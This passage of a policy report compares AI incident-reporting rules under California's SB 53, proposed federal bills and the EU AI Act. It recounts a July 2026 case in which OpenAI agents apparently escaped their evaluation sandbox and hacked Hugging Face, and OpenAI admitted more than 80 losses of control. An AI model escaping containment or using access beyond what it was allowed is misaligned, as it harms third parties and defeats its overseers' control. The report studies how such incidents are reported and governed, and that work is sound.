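Large developers also send the OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The summaries could cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the July attack. But they describe what a company thinks might happen, so a company that expects no trouble has little to report.

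### What the Office of Emergency Services may do with a report

The office takes reports through an online portal under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also use it confidentially. That could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does. However, the office must review only the developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

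The OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They don't need the developer's permission, so originator control does not apply.

Reports submitted to the OES are exempt from California's public records law. Federal public records law would govern the release of any copy held by a federal agency. The California exemption may not cover an urgent warning that a developer gave only to the police.

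From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### The law's first year

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Secrecy makes compliance hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell a developer with nothing to report from one that is hiding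 something.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says one reason for the gap is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. The attack fell outside the other three categories because it injured nobody and caused nothing close to catastrophic damage.

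The attorney general learned much more by investigating. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which California alleges is more than it had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint puts the number of publicly reported cases at 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third. The first annual summary could therefore list no incidents after a year in which one developer admitted to dozens.

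A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of an incident, which caused the trouble in 2026.

In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed strengthening the law by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The July attack fits that description well. But the state would learn nothing from monitoring that alerts only the developer, so the amendment would also need a duty to report to the state.

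Newsom signed two related laws in September. One creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If a developer hired an auditor who read its logs, the auditor could find incidents that the developer should have reported. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made annual audits compulsory, and Wiener believes it would have covered the July attack.

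*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and concludes that California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined the OES.

### Federal attempts to replace state reporting

Under SB 53, the OES may let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if California receives no reports under it. Developers would avoid reporting twice, but the OES could lose its main source of information.

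The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

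The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, is aimed most directly at incident reporting. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in that area. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as a target. Reports would go to a new official at the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could also choose to receive them.

This would arguably be an improvement for incident data. Under the summary's definition, any theft of weights or loss of control counts even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July attack. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

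Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text was still unreleased in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Deciding which law is weaker may be difficult, because a federal law could define incidents more broadly than SB 53 but allow more time to report them.

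Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers has a fair point about incident reports, because staff dealing with an emergency shouldn't have to fill in several different forms. A common form would solve that without removing any state's right to receive it. As of early December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and SB 53 remained in force.

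### Two reporting routes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates separate duties for general models and for particular uses of AI.

**Providers of the most capable general models** report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

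**Providers of high-risk systems** report to the market surveillance authority, a product safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. That authority then informs the Commission. High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education and credit decisions, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

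A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of even one person, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (for example, by a discriminatory hiring system), or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Event | California | EU: most capable models, under the code | EU: high-risk systems |
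|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 15 days, if it fits one of the four categories | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | The same | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Other serious harm | The same | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the maximum reporting times, and an EU provider may file an incomplete first report and add to it later. The provider of a high-risk system must also tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident.

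Suppose a school exam-marking system unlawfully gives lower marks to disabled pupils. Its maker would report to the national authority. If the fault came from the general-purpose model it was built on, the model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office. Someone would then have to notice that the two reports described the same problem.

It is uncertain whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The code's five-day deadline seems to fit the attack, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was internal.

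The AI Office has stronger powers than the OES to follow up a report. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Officials may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once they no longer need it.

National authorities and the Commission may exchange information with each other and share it with regulators outside the EU that have suitable confidentiality agreements. Before anyone discloses sensitive information about AI used by police or border agencies, they must consult the authority that supplied the information and the agency using the system. This is a weak form of originator control, because disclosure does not require the consent of either body and the company that made the system has no part in the consultation.

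Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist could argue that such an interest exists, whereas California's exemption does not allow that argument. National authorities follow their own countries' access laws.

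### Why removing the name is not enough

SektorCERT could hide 22 victims among 300 members. California's annual summary will have to hide incidents among perhaps half a dozen developers.

Suppose six companies are equally likely to have had the incident, and the summary states only that one of them lost control of an agent. A reader who guesses has a 1/6 chance of naming the right company. If the summary adds that the agent ran on rented machines, and only two of the six rent machines, the chance rises to 1/2. In general, if *k* companies fit every published detail, the chance is 1/*k*.

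Competitors have the most to gain commercially from identifying the developer behind an incident, and they are also the hardest to hide it from, because each knows that the incident was not its own. Before any detail is released, an uninvolved developer has a 1/5 chance of guessing correctly. If the report then reveals that the developer rents machines, and only two companies do, the uninvolved one can name the other with certainty.

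Some companies are probably more likely than others to be the source of an incident. If one developer runs half of all agent tests, and incidents are proportional to tests, a reader who always names that developer will be right half the time without knowing any details, and will blame the wrong company the rest of the time.

**Aggregation** hides individual events in a total. Suppose the summary gives only a count of four incidents, each equally likely to have come from any of the six developers and independent of the others. The chance that a particular developer had at least one is

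1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%.

Nobody can match an incident to a company, but all six companies now fall under about equal suspicion, including any that had no incidents. Engineers also can't tell from a total whether the four incidents had the same cause. Sorting them by type would help, but with so few incidents, a category may contain only one, and its label then describes a single event. Combining several years would make the categories larger but would not add any companies, so a distinctive detail would still point to the same one or two.

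**Delay** mainly reduces the harm that identification can do. After a year, a developer has probably fixed the weakness and may have retired the model. The chance of identification can still rise as lawsuits and former employees reveal more. Delay also makes warnings less useful. If the OES reviews an incident just after it finishes one annual summary, readers will wait about a year for the next. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's disclosure followed OpenAI's within ten days. A delayed report can still teach a lasting lesson, such as not leaving passwords where agents can find them, but it comes too late to help a company that has the same flaw today.

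### A proposal with powers to contain an incident

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US system in which the agency that receives reports could also act on them. It has three stages:

1. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat.
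2. The developer reports any event that weakens a claim in that case, immediately and within 24 hours at most. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency containment to limit the harm.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the system and the relevant documents. It can then require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their security.

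The definition of an incident is the most original part. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a technically able person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so with the model's help, the developer must report it, even if it causes no damage. The definition therefore covers near misses automatically and adapts to each model.

But the developer also writes the claims, so a company that made vague claims would have fewer events to report than one that made precise claims. The agency would need to reject vague cases before release, which would make the system close to a licensing scheme.

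Ortega bases the design on the US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In aviation, one body investigates accidents and another makes the rules, whereas the proposal gives both jobs, along with containment, to a single agency. The comparison with aviation therefore supports the proposal less than it first appears to. Anthropic's forced withdrawals in June show why developers might hesitate to report to such an agency.

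The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar but more limited power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use over an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits would make the power easier for developers to accept, and the provisional order would still let the Secretary act quickly.

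The bill's power would also cover internal use. Ortega's proposal covers incidents caused by publicly released systems and mentions internal ones only as a possible extension. As written, it would not have covered most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Public access and confidentiality

SB 53 contains findings that support both transparency and confidentiality. In the opening findings, the legislature declared that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that voluntary reporting by developers had been inconsistent. In the closing findings, it justified the public records exemption by saying that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

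The second point is strongest in the first days after an incident, when others may still have the same weakness and the attacker may still be active. It gets weaker with time, but the exemption has no end date.

Confidentiality may also encourage candour. This benefit matters less when reporting is compulsory, but still matters somewhat because the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a company that feared bad publicity would probably read it narrowly.

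Public access would let outsiders check the government as well as the companies, much as Forescout checked SektorCERT. Without it, people outside government would be unlikely to find out if the OES misread a report or did nothing about it. Public access would also help customers. A hospital choosing between two models would want to know which developer had repeatedly lost control of its agents, and it could not learn this from an anonymised OES summary.

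Much of the dispute is about two kinds of information. The company's name, the date and the type of harm serve accountability and rarely help an attacker, while the method of attack helps both defenders and attackers. KQED points out that California already requires companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar rule for escaped models. A company can tell customers about a data breach without explaining how to repeat it, and it could announce an AI incident in the same way. SAFE's draft calls for members to publish roughly this kind of report but gives them broad grounds for withholding it.

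SB 53 has a stricter rule for the safety documents that developers must publish, but not for incident reports. A developer may remove sensitive passages from the safety documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
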